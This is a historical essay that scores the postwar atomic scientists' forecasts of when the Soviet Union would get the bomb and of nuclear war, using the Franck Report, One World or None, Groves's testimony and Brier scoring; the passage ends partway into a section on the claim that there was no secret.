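# The atomic scientists' forecasts of the arms race and nuclear war, and how they turned out

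## Who the atomic scientists were and how their forecasts can be scored

The atomic scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and colleagues who later joined them in warning the public about the new weapon. From 1945 to about 1950 they ran a campaign, usually called the scientists' movement, through magazines, radio, films, lectures and visits to American congressmen. Much of their message consisted of forecasts that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no secret or defense would protect anyone, and that war would come unless nations put atomic energy under common control. Enough time has passed to compare most of these forecasts with what happened.

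### The bomb project and the Franck Report

According to *Out of the nuclear shadow* (Mian, 2015), 600,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program that produced the bomb. As many as 160,000 worked on it at one time, in mines, laboratories and factories across 39 states. The project was almost entirely hidden, and Congress did not know it existed. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the American bomb was finished.

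On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton told scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago branch, and seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Rabinowitch drafted their report, dated 11 June, but later credited its emphasis on not bombing Japan to Franck and Szilard.

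Historians mostly remember the report for that plea, but it also made forecasts, five weeks before the first atomic explosion. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and the Soviet Union was too large to have no uranium. It predicted that without an effective international agreement, an arms race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Within ten years they might have bombs weighing less than a ton that could each destroy several square miles of a city.

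The committee also concluded that a bigger stockpile would not keep the country safe by deterring attackers, because an enemy who expected to lose a long contest would be more tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs planted in American cities beforehand. It thought the race was "likely" to lead to war. Apart from an agreement, the only protection its seven members could think of was to scatter the industry and population of the big cities across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

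Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was away, and Franck had to leave it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Rabinowitch later recalled the feeling of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

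### The scientists' movement

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other project sites began to organize. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* puts their number at about a thousand and describes almost all the founders as rank-and-file researchers in their twenties and thirties. They kept fairly quiet for two months at the War Department's request. On 3 October, the May-Johnson bill reached Congress. The scientists read it as a plan to hand atomic research to the military, and they now had a specific proposal to oppose.

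By November they had a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon merged into a Federation of American Scientists open to every scientist. The federation's *Our History* reports nearly 2,500 members by 1948. Its volunteers helped defeat the May-Johnson bill and pass the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian control. The scientists wanted international control even more, under an authority that could inspect or own atomic materials and plants. That effort ended in deadlock at the United Nations in 1948, and by 1950 a shortage of money and political attacks had nearly ended the movement.

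Two other organizations matter for the forecasts. Rabinowitch, Hyman Goldsmith and John Simpson founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in September 1945 and published the first issue that December, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The movement debated its ideas in the journal, which had a circulation of about 16,000 after a year. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists followed in 1946, mainly to raise money. Albert Einstein was its chairman, and the other members were Harold Urey, Hans Bethe, Selig Hecht, Thorfin Hogness, Philip Morse, Linus Pauling, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf. Einstein and Pauling had never held posts in the Manhattan Project, but they count as atomic scientists here because they campaigned with people who had, and the public saw them as part of the same group.

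### *One World or None*

The movement's best-known publication was *One World or None*, a paperback that McGraw-Hill put on sale for a dollar on 18 March 1946. Katharine Way of the Chicago laboratory and her friend Dexter Masters edited the book, which contains essays by seventeen people and a closing chapter by the Federation. The contributors included Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Bethe, Urey and Szilard, as well as two non-scientists, General H. H. Arnold of the Army Air Forces and the columnist Walter Lippmann. The book sold about 100,000 copies.

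Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis on the movement, goes through the book in order. Philip Morrison opens with an imagined atomic bombing of New York. The next chapters cover the physics of fission, nuclear power, the economics of bombing, the hopelessness of defense, the smuggling of bombs into cities, and the time another country would need to build one. Irving Langmuir, a chemist, then discusses how to get along with the Soviet Union, and Urey describes what would happen to American democracy if arms control failed. The editors put a formal break between the "facts" and the proposed "solutions" after Urey's chapter, so they counted both his and Langmuir's chapters as "facts".

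Elmer Davis, a political commentator who had run the wartime Office of War Information, found the contributors convincing in their own fields but complained at the time of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Sixty years later, Ivan Oelrich introduced a reissue in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*. He praised the technical chapters as prescient but called the political predictions "more mixed", and pointed out that none of the contributors had foreseen a world divided between two superpowers.

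### The six statements

The movement's claims are easiest to examine in the list of six that the Emergency Committee announced at a press conference in Princeton on 17 November 1946, at the start of a campaign for $1,000,000. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed the full list. The committee called each claim a statement of fact, but not all of them look like facts when sorted by the kind of knowledge each would need.

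| | Statement | Kind | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atomic bombs "can now be made cheaply and in large numbers", and will become more destructive | Technical | How cheap, how many, how much more destructive |
| 2 | No "military defense against atomic bombs" exists, and nobody should expect one | Technical | Whether a defense that stops some of the bombs counts |
| 3 | "Other nations can rediscover our secret processes by themselves." | Technical | Which nations, and how soon |
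| 4 | Preparedness against atomic war "is futile" and, if tried, will ruin the social order | Mixed | What counts as preparedness, and as ruin |
| 5 | If war breaks out, "atomic bombs will be used", and will surely destroy civilization | Mixed | Which wars, and how many bombs |
| 6 | The only solution is "international control of atomic energy" and, ultimately, an end to war | Political | What counts as a solution |

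A physicist could speak with authority on the first three. The fourth combines a judgment about weapons with a prediction about how a society would behave under threat. In the fifth, the damage depends on physics and the size of arsenals, but whether governments would use the bomb at all depends on the decisions of frightened politicians. The sixth rules out every other way of living with the weapon, which nuclear physics can neither support nor refute.

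None of the six statements has a date or a probability. Franck and his colleagues had given dates and indicated how confident they were. They called the arms race "certain" and war "likely", and said it "might" take three or four years. They were writing in secret for the Secretary of War. Seventeen months later, the Emergency Committee was asking the public for money and left out such qualifications. In a fundraising letter the following January, Einstein (1947) strengthened the third statement, that others could rediscover the processes, to "there is no secret".

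### Scoring a public prediction

To score a forecast, we have to establish exactly what the forecaster predicted, by when, on what condition, and with what confidence. A forecast's horizon is the period within which the event is supposed to happen. A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens or doesn't happen. If the condition is never met, the forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the forecaster.

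Urey supplies a good specimen. At a meeting of the Emergency Committee in the summer of 1947, as Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) reported, he predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of atomic bombs in eight years, or sooner if it was lucky. He also believed that once the Russians could make bombs, war would be inevitable. (This is the reporter's paraphrase; only "unless they were lucky" stands in quotation marks.)

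The first prediction has an event and a horizon, roughly the middle of 1955. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949 and had a stockpile well before 1955, so the prediction was right as an outer limit but several years too late as a best guess. Urey's remark about luck makes it hard to know which he meant. The second prediction is conditional, and its condition came true in 1949. Urey expressed complete confidence in it but gave no horizon. Strictly, no number of peaceful years can refute "war is inevitable", so anyone scoring it must supply a deadline. An honest scorer would state that deadline openly and check whether a different one would change the result.

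Where a forecaster states a probability, there is a standard measure. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(q - o)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone in 1946 had given a 90 percent chance both to a Soviet bomb by the end of 1950 and to a nuclear war by the end of 1955. The Soviets did have a bomb by then, so the first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. There was no nuclear war, so the second scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 0.41. A person who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is better, because the confident miss on the war outweighs the accurate forecast of the bomb. Someone equally sure of the bomb who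 gave the war only a 20 percent chance would have averaged 0.025.

The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and a forecaster states $q$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and this is smallest when $q = p$. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best to state exactly what he believes. Exaggerating to wake people up costs points on average, and so does hedging to stay out of trouble.

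The atomic scientists rarely gave numbers, so computing a Brier score for them requires translating their words into probabilities. "Inevitable" has to be close to 1, but "likely" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.9. It therefore makes sense to compute the score at both ends of the range and trust only the conclusions that hold at both. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a moderate probability. Ten years of peace count heavily against a person who was sure of war in that time, but only slightly against one who put it at 20 percent.

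### Where the scoring can go wrong

The most common problem is vague wording, as in the fifth statement. If "war" means any war involving a country with atomic bombs, the Korean War refuted the statement, since the United States fought there from 1950 to 1953 and used no atomic bombs. If it means a war between two countries that both have them, Korea hardly tests it. The verdict depends almost entirely on the reading, and critics and admirers will each choose the one that suits them.

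Some quotations were changed before they reached the reader, and the Franck Report is a surprisingly bad case for such a famous document. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, traced how Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify it in January 1946, received a list of eight required changes, and printed the censored text in the *Bulletin* that May. Several differences that bear on forecasting are not on the list. In the original, the committee expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence". The first test, in July 1945, was already about that size, and the edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), uses the same figure for what bombs may be able to do "at present". In the original, the committee also doubted that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's will or ability to resist. The edited text omits this doubt. Wellerstein noticed other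 unlisted changes of wording and could not tell who had made them. A reader of the edited version will think the committee foresaw more than it did.

Smaller discrepancies are common. The original summary describes bombs destroying more than five square miles of a city. The edited summary changes the figure to ten, which the museum's history quotes as the committee's finding of June 1945. The body of the original also mentions ten, so an editor may have changed the summary just to match it. Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in *One World or None* how long another industrial country would need to build a bomb. Drueding reports their estimate as six years, while Time's *Science* page, reviewing the book in 1946, reported it as about five. The one-year difference matters because the first Soviet test came three and a half years after publication.

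People also remember forecasts selectively. *Time* ran its report of the 1947 meeting under the headline "Two-Thirds", after Einstein's remark that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth. The headline left out Urey's prediction of eight years, the only one in the article that a reader could later check against a calendar. A record built from the lines people remember will favor lurid forecasts or lucky ones, depending on who remembers them. Scoring every item on a fixed list, such as the six statements, avoids this bias.

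The last difficulty is that the scientists disagreed with one another. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a telegram supporting the May-Johnson bill in October 1945, while younger scientists were organizing to defeat it. Drueding counts all three, with Compton, among the senior figures who stayed outside the movement, yet Oppenheimer and Compton both wrote for *One World or None*. A forecast should therefore be attributed only to the people who made or signed it. Urey believed that war was inevitable, but his prominence is not enough to show that the Federation's 2,500 members agreed.

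The same rule covers allies who had no part in building the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell launched a manifesto with Einstein in 1955, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a chemist, declared in 1959 that scientists have "the future in their bones", as Mian recalls. Both men shaped what the public took to be scientific opinion about nuclear war, so their forecasts are worth scoring, but under their own names and separately from those of the atomic scientists. The 1955 manifesto is a joint document and belongs partly to each group. It also came after the movement had ended and the hydrogen bomb had arrived, and its signatories knew things about the weapons that nobody could have known in 1946.

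## When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

The Soviet bomb is the easiest of the predicted events to score, because many people made numerical forecasts and historians know when it happened. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at 7:00 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, telephoned an observer who had attended American tests in 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" It did, and Beria called Stalin, who already knew because he had his own man at the site.

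The Soviet government kept the test quiet. The historian Michael Gordin suggests in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that it feared an American attack before it had built up a stockpile. Washington found out through an Air Force weather plane that flew a routine route from Japan to Alaska on 1 September with filters for catching radioactive debris, as Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The news surprised almost everyone, even people whose forecasts had been about right.

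### The forecasts and their errors

Most of the predictions in the table come from Gordin, who traced them to hearings, letters and newspapers. Irving Langmuir's comes from Time's *World War III Preview*, a 1946 review of *One World or None*. Harold Urey's comes from Time's *Two-Thirds* (1947). The Denver figure comes from a dispatch that Leo Szilard kept among his press clippings, beside Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Text outside quotation marks is paraphrased.

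A plus sign means that the forecaster expected the bomb later than it came. Each horizon starts on the day the statement was made or published, except for the Franck Report, which counts from the first demonstration of the bomb, taken here as Hiroshima.

| Who | When | Wording | Date implied | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | "three or four years to overcome our present head start" | August 1948 to August 1949 | −1.1 to −0.1 |
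| Leslie Groves | 28 September 1945 | Three years for the science; five for industry "by major effort", or seven to ten in peacetime | 1953 to 1958 | +4.1 to +9.1 |
| Groves | 9 October 1945 | "from 5 to 20 years" | 1950 to 1965 | +1.1 to +16.1 |
| Leo Szilard | 18 October 1945 | Perhaps six years | October 1951 | +2.1 |
| Groves | 29 November 1945 | "15 to 20 years", "more likely the latter" | 1960 to 1965 | +11.3 to +16.3 |
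| Denver conference | 10 December 1945 | "three to five years" | December 1948 to December 1950 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 10 December 1945 | "perhaps two years" | December 1947 | −1.7 |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe | March 1946 | About five years | March 1951 | +1.6 |
| Irving Langmuir | March 1946 | Perhaps three years | March 1949 | −0.4 |
| Harold Urey | Summer 1947 | A stockpile in eight years "unless they were lucky" | Mid-1955 | +5.8, but for a stockpile |
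| J. Robert Oppenheimer | 14 April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Cannot be computed |
| Arthur Compton | 1 May 1948 | At least four years; "I won't be surprised if they don't get it before 1970" | May 1952 or much later | +2.7 or more |
| CIA | 20 September 1948 | Earliest date "mid-1950"; probable date "mid-1953" | 1950 and 1953 | +0.8 and +3.8 |
| William Laurence, journalist | 6 November 1948 | "about four years, as of today" | November 1952 | +3.2 |

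The forecasts became less accurate as the first Soviet bomb came closer. Five forecasts by scientists in 1945 and 1946 (the Franck Report, Szilard, the Denver conference, Seitz and Bethe, and Langmuir) missed by one year on average, taking the middle of each range. Some were too early and some too late. In 1948, when the bomb was less than a year and a half away, Compton, Laurence and the CIA missed by about three years on average, even using Compton's minimum and ignoring his figure of 1970.

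Oppenheimer gave no date, so his error can't be measured in years, but the Soviet Union got the bomb sixteen months after he wrote the letter. Confronted with it at his 1954 security hearing, he conceded, "This was a bad guess."

Forecasts missing from the table include more late dates and one far earlier than any listed. In 1948 an engineer writing in *Look* magazine named 1954, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). According to press reports, the physicist Mark Oliphant said in 1945 that any nation could have the bomb within six months. Time's *Heads Up*, from the early postwar period, put the American lead at two or three years. Vandenberg first estimated two years, then within a few months changed this to at most five. The scientists' early forecasts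 look good partly because other forecasts ranged so widely on both sides of them.

### What Groves said

General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in about two months of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. At a War Department meeting in September 1945, he split the work into science and industry. Gordin reads the result as an estimate of ten years, though the stages add up to eight years for a major effort and as many as thirteen at a peacetime pace. In October, Groves told a House committee 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard a country tried and how far it abandoned secrecy. In November, he told senators 15 to 20 years. He presented this as a repeat of his House testimony, although the House passage that Gordin quotes starts at five.

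The transcript of the hearings before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) shows that Groves estimated the Russians would need 15 to 20 years, though he allowed that it might take longer, perhaps "40 to 50". Time reported Langmuir scoffing at Groves for having told a Senate committee "20 to 60 years", but Groves did not give that range on either day of his testimony. Perhaps Langmuir or Time's reviewer combined the two ranges.

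Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years applied to a country working "in complete secrecy" and making everything itself. He thought a country with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, would take five to seven years, probably seven. He also told the senators that "in any case" the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems. Even five years ran to November 1950, fifteen months after the first Soviet test, so his forecast was too long whichever condition the Soviet Union met.

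When Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, asked Groves whether his estimate was a guess, he answered, "Yes, sir, it is a guess." But Groves thought he had a better basis for guessing than anyone else. He expected other nations to catch up on the basic science in about two years, but thought the factories would be harder. At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, the DuPont company had over 10,000 subcontractors. Groves thought that at least half of them supplied something that required special know-how, and American industry had needed more than eighteen months to learn some of it. He also cited the electromagnetic plant for separating uranium, where each element worked alone, but the whole process didn't work properly until experienced managers had struggled with it for months.

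When McMahon pointed out that scientists on the project had other estimates, Groves replied that some did and some didn't, depending on how much they had seen of the industrial problems. He also dismissed Oliphant's reported estimate of six months as "an absolute impossibility", and he was right on that point.

### How Seitz and Bethe reached five years

The most careful public forecast was "How Close Is the Danger?", Seitz and Bethe's essay in *One World or None*. Drueding gives its estimate as six years, and *Time* gives it as five. Five is better supported, because Gordin also gives that figure and cites the page in the book. The forecast was off by 1.6 years if the estimate was five years and by 2.6 if it was six. Either way, it was far closer than Groves's.

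Seitz and Bethe asked how long it would take the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina (alone or with other South American countries), Sweden or Switzerland to build a bomb. They didn't claim inside knowledge of any of these countries. According to Gordin, they assessed each country's incentive, scientific talent, technological ability, starting point and access to uranium.

A country must first want a bomb badly enough to pay for one. After Hiroshima the Soviet leadership plainly did, though Groves was much less sure of this in 1945. He told the senators that he knew of no other country pursuing the bomb with anything like American vigor, and that foreigners were still "talking" and working in their laboratories.

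Many of the physicists had met the leading Soviet nuclear physicists before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, so they were better placed than Groves to judge Soviet talent. The Franck Report had already argued, correctly, that Soviet scientists understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and had the experience to retrace the American steps. Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers and, according to Gordin, cited it publicly to justify his long estimates for a Soviet bomb, although he too expected other nations to master the basic science fairly quickly.

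Technological ability was the requirement in doubt. A country needed an industry that could either separate the rare fissionable form of uranium from the common one or make plutonium in reactors. Sweden and Switzerland had fine engineers and no war damage, while the Soviet Union had lost much of its industry to the German invasion. Anyone who predicted that it would take the same five years as an undamaged country had to assume that its size and determination would make up for this loss.

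Countries that started later had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans hadn't known in 1942. Groves admitted that choosing between the possible technical routes had been a large part of his problem, and that the choice probably mattered less once everyone knew the Americans had succeeded. The Soviet Union was also further ahead than Western readers could tell. Its scientists had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had given them a good deal more. An estimate of five years from 1946 turned out to be too long, as one would expect given this hidden head start.

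Uranium was the last requirement, and in 1946 almost nobody outside a small circle of officials knew how much was available. A shortage delayed the Soviet bomb but did not prevent it, because uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it.

As Time reported it, the essay's conclusion was about what almost any industrial nation *could* do. Of the six candidates, only the Soviet Union tested a bomb within five years. China didn't test one until 1964, and Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina never did. The essay forecast Soviet behavior well, but its general claim about industrial countries is hard to test because most of them never tried to build a bomb. This suggests that incentive affected the outcome more than the other four factors did.

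### Why the people with more secrets guessed longer

Gordin concludes from the forecasts that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates of the less informed were more accurate, though still too long.

Uranium explains part of this. Groves's Combined Development Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and the arrangement was highly secret. At the Senate hearing, Senator Hart noticed that the estimate left out raw materials and asked whether Groves wanted to add anything. Groves answered, "Not in an open hearing, sir," so the senators did not hear one of the main reasons for the estimate.

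Groves had cornered only the known deposits of uranium. Hardly anyone had searched for it before the war, because it had few uses other than as a yellow pigment. His secret was true and important, but it misled him about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

The other part of the explanation is Stalin's power. Groves thought the Soviet economy was too ruined to build a nuclear industry in a few years, and under normal circumstances he might have been right. But Stalin could deprive civilians, send prospectors across Central Asia, take factories from Central and Eastern Europe and keep a huge army mobilized, all at once and without fear of unrest. Gordin writes that neither Groves nor anyone else had counted on this.

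Groves considered both coercion and hardship in his testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. When Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked him about slave labor, Groves said it was useless for anything except "plain physical labor, like shoveling dirt", because in a complicated plant one resentful man could turn a valve and nobody would know. He gave the example of American prisoners in a Japanese machine shop. He also said that other governments would have to consider how far to cut their people's rations, and possibly how much to borrow from the United States, to build the plants. He expected forced labor to fail in a delicate industry and hardship to hold governments back, but Stalin's government proved him wrong about both.

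Gordin's first conclusion needs some care, because some of the short forecasts came from insiders. Franck's committee worked inside the Chicago laboratory, and Bethe had headed the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. They knew many secrets but did not have Groves's view of the ore supply and the factories.

The estimates are also hard to compare because they were made at different times. Except for Groves's, the insiders' long estimates date from 1948, while most of the scientists' short ones date from 1945 and 1946. Compton took part in the Denver conference that concluded in December 1945 that other nations needed three to five years to build a bomb, though this may not have been exactly his own opinion. By 1948 he was predicting a Soviet bomb in 1952 at the earliest and perhaps not until 1970. He probably had not learned more secrets about the bomb project in between, since he had gone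 back to running a university. Two years without a Soviet test may have made a Soviet bomb seem remote.

The forecasters' interests could have produced much the same pattern. The Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, favored an early Soviet date, and the Navy favored a late one that gave it time to stay relevant. Marginal Revolution singles out the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right, but it also had the most to gain from a near threat. The scientists' movement and Groves also had interests that fit their forecasts. The movement wanted quick action on international control, and Groves had spent years enforcing secrecy and had reason to think it would work. There are too few forecasters to cleanly separate the effects of access, timing and interest.

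The estimates by Szilard and by Seitz and Bethe were too long, but Langmuir's three years and the Franck Report's entire range fall a little before the first test, and the Denver range includes it. So the claim that the shorter estimates were all too long is also slightly too strong.

### What "having the bomb" meant

Forecasters often gave the same number of years for different events. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, having a working reactor, having a plant that produces fuel for weapons, testing a bomb successfully, having a stockpile, or having aircraft that can carry bombs to American cities. These achievements can be years apart. Gordin calls this the problem of specification and argues that it made agreement look stronger than it was. If ten experts all said five years, listeners heard a consensus, though the experts might have had different events in mind and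 contradictory reasons.

It also let someone who said "five years" in 1945 say it again in 1947 and 1949 without feeling that he had been wrong, because "five years" had come to mean five years from now. A forecast whose date keeps moving back can never be late, so it is almost useless to planners. The clearest example is the CIA's memorandum of September 1948. Its earliest date, mid-1950, was five years after the first American explosions, and its probable date, mid-1953, was about five years after the memorandum.

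The entries in the table have the same problem. Urey predicted a stockpile, so the error of nearly six years is unfair to him. The Franck Report distinguished overcoming the American "head start" from drawing level. Overcoming the head start most naturally means reaching the point the Americans had reached in 1945, but the report didn't spell this out. Groves was fairly clear that he meant the time it would take to "produce a bomb" and catch up with the American position in November 1945.

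The forecasts can also be checked against the second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, as a very rough marker of when the country had more than one device. Against that date, Szilard's six years is almost exactly right, Seitz and Bethe are half a year early, and the CIA's probable date is less than two years late. The Franck Report is two to three years too early. Using the later date changes how the physicists rank, but Groves's 15 to 20 years is still at least nine years too late.

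### Whether the physicists were right for the right reasons

Gordin thinks the physicists' forecast was close even though engineers like Groves understood the difficulty better. In his account, the physicists believed that the key to building a bomb was the physics, which wasn't especially hard, while the engineers believed that it was the industry. A shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most, as Groves had predicted. Stalin overcame these obstacles through terror, causing enormous human suffering. Physics was the only part of the work that terror couldn't speed up, so the total time was close to the physicists' estimate.

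If this is correct, the physicists' forecast was accurate because they overlooked obstacles to the Soviet project and the government's ruthlessness happened to make up for the delay. A less ruthless government might have tested its first bomb in 1953, and the CIA's forecast would then have been more accurate than theirs.

The best reply is in the Franck Report, which addressed two of the engineers' objections before the war ended. Franck and colleagues considered whether the United States could monopolize uranium. They conceded that Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but noted that the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside Western control and that the Soviet Union was already mining radium at home. They judged the chance that a country with a fifth of the earth's land would contain no large reserves "too small to serve as a basis for security". They knew less about uranium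 than Groves did but reasoned about it better, because they treated the known deposits as a sample of what was in the ground.

The report also considered American industrial superiority, but less convincingly. It argued that superior industry would give the United States more and better bombs without making it safe from a surprise attack. That may be true, but it doesn't address how quickly the damaged Soviet economy could build its first plant. The report described governments with "unlimited power" over where people lived and where factories went, but used the point only to show that the Soviet Union could scatter its cities more easily than the United States could. It didn't consider that a government with the same power could also build a bomb industry quickly.

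A simpler defense of the short estimates starts from the time the Americans had taken, about three and a half years. Someone who assumed in August 1945 that another determined great power would need as long would have named February 1949, and been wrong by less than seven months. The Soviets were poorer, but they knew that the bomb worked, and the Americans had wasted time. Leviero reported that Szilard told senators that needless secrecy between laboratories had delayed the work by eighteen months. Groves thought that with his wartime authority he could repeat the whole job in two years. The time saved would make up for some of the damage to Soviet industry, though nobody in 1945 could have said how much.

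Germany's failure to build a bomb is a problem for this defense. Germany had excellent physicists and an early start, and many American scientists had believed that its bomb project was ahead of theirs. So by 1945 respect for foreign physicists had already misled the Americans once, and there were two examples to judge from, an American project that succeeded in three and a half years and a German one that failed. Talent evidently wasn't enough. A forecaster also had to judge whether the government would commit the resources, and the physicists had no special expertise in that.

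The scientists therefore deserve credit for their judgment of Soviet talent and uranium, and for assuming that the Soviet government would want the bomb very much, but little for their judgment of Soviet industry, which was the largest part of the work. On that evidence, Gordin's verdict is a fair criticism of the slogan that the bomb was only a matter of physics. It is somewhat harsh on the Franck Report and on Seitz and Bethe, who at least included industry and uranium among the factors.

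Time reported that after Truman announced the Soviet atomic explosion, Urey said, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." Others had been right about the date, but only two years earlier Urey had allowed the Soviet Union eight years to build a stockpile.

### The intelligence failure

Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, blames institutions for the American government's need to rely on guesses about the Soviet bomb. During the war, the United States had found out what it needed to know about the German project. Groves took control of all atomic intelligence in 1943. His organization collected information from many kinds of sources, had capable people to analyze it, and persuaded skeptical leaders of its conclusions. In 1944 it established that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war.

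After the war the government dismantled much of this apparatus and rebuilt it without urgency. According to Houghton, the new system failed at collecting information, analyzing it and getting it to policymakers. Several agencies gathered fragments, but nobody had a full picture. Analysts filled the gaps with speculation, often based only on the American and German experiences, with no information from the Soviet Union. They told leaders there was plenty of time, so the leaders saw no urgent need to improve the intelligence, and the next estimates were no better.

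Gordin puts more weight on how hard it was to find out what the Soviets were doing. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens and dropping them back in by air, but the Soviet authorities arrested almost all of them immediately and shot them. Soviet public statements didn't help either. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", nearly two years before the Soviet Union had one.

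Houghton objects that historians have taken Soviet secrecy for granted and so never measured how badly the Americans did. His main evidence is the earlier success in investigating Germany's bomb program. The comparison is imperfect because Allied armies were advancing into Europe in 1944 and investigators could follow them into laboratories, which nobody could do in Russia. Soviet secrecy may explain part of the American failure, but it can't explain why American agencies didn't put together the fragments they had, or why so few people thought the matter pressing.

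They differ more sharply over what would have helped. If Houghton is right, forecasters needed more Soviet evidence and less borrowing from the American example. Yet the American example, used without adjustment, gave a better date than almost any expert did. The large errors came when people added years for Soviet backwardness, an adjustment that required evidence from Russia they didn't have.

Houghton overstates the agreement in describing a consensus among intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and politicians that 1953 was the earliest probable date. None of the scientists' public forecasts of 1945 and 1946 was that late, and the CIA distinguished the earliest date from the probable one. The agency's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for the official best judgment, and the first appeared in a single paragraph on 31 October 1946, according to a history published by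 the CIA.

A few weeks after the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", and said the agency's estimate was off by only a few months. That was roughly true of mid-1950, which the CIA had called the earliest possible date, but the test came almost four years before mid-1953, the date it had called probable. Burr notes that some members of Congress did not accept Hillenkoetter's defense.

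## The claim that there was no secret to keep

When the atomic scientists told the public that "there is no secret", they were arguing against a popular idea of what the secret was. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, a report from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) recalled a widespread postwar belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper".

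The slogan combined three claims: that foreign physicists knew the physics of the bomb or could work it out, that foreign engineers could repeat the industrial work without American help, and that secrecy would therefore gain the United States little time. The claims need separate scores because a country can understand a bomb and still lack the factories to make one.

### What physicists already knew

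Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the American government's official account of the bomb project. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth (1962) listed what scientists around the world had understood by 1940. They knew that neutrons split uranium, releasing energy and more neutrons, and that a chain reaction might therefore explode. They knew that the rare uranium-235 splits more readily than the common uranium-238, and they understood the principle of every method the project later used to separate the two. They even expected that uranium-238 could be turned into plutonium, a new element that would also split.

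Once physicists had heard of fission, the next steps came quickly. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study of secrecy, spying and costs in the wartime programs, Ord (2022) notes that Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway recounts that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish.

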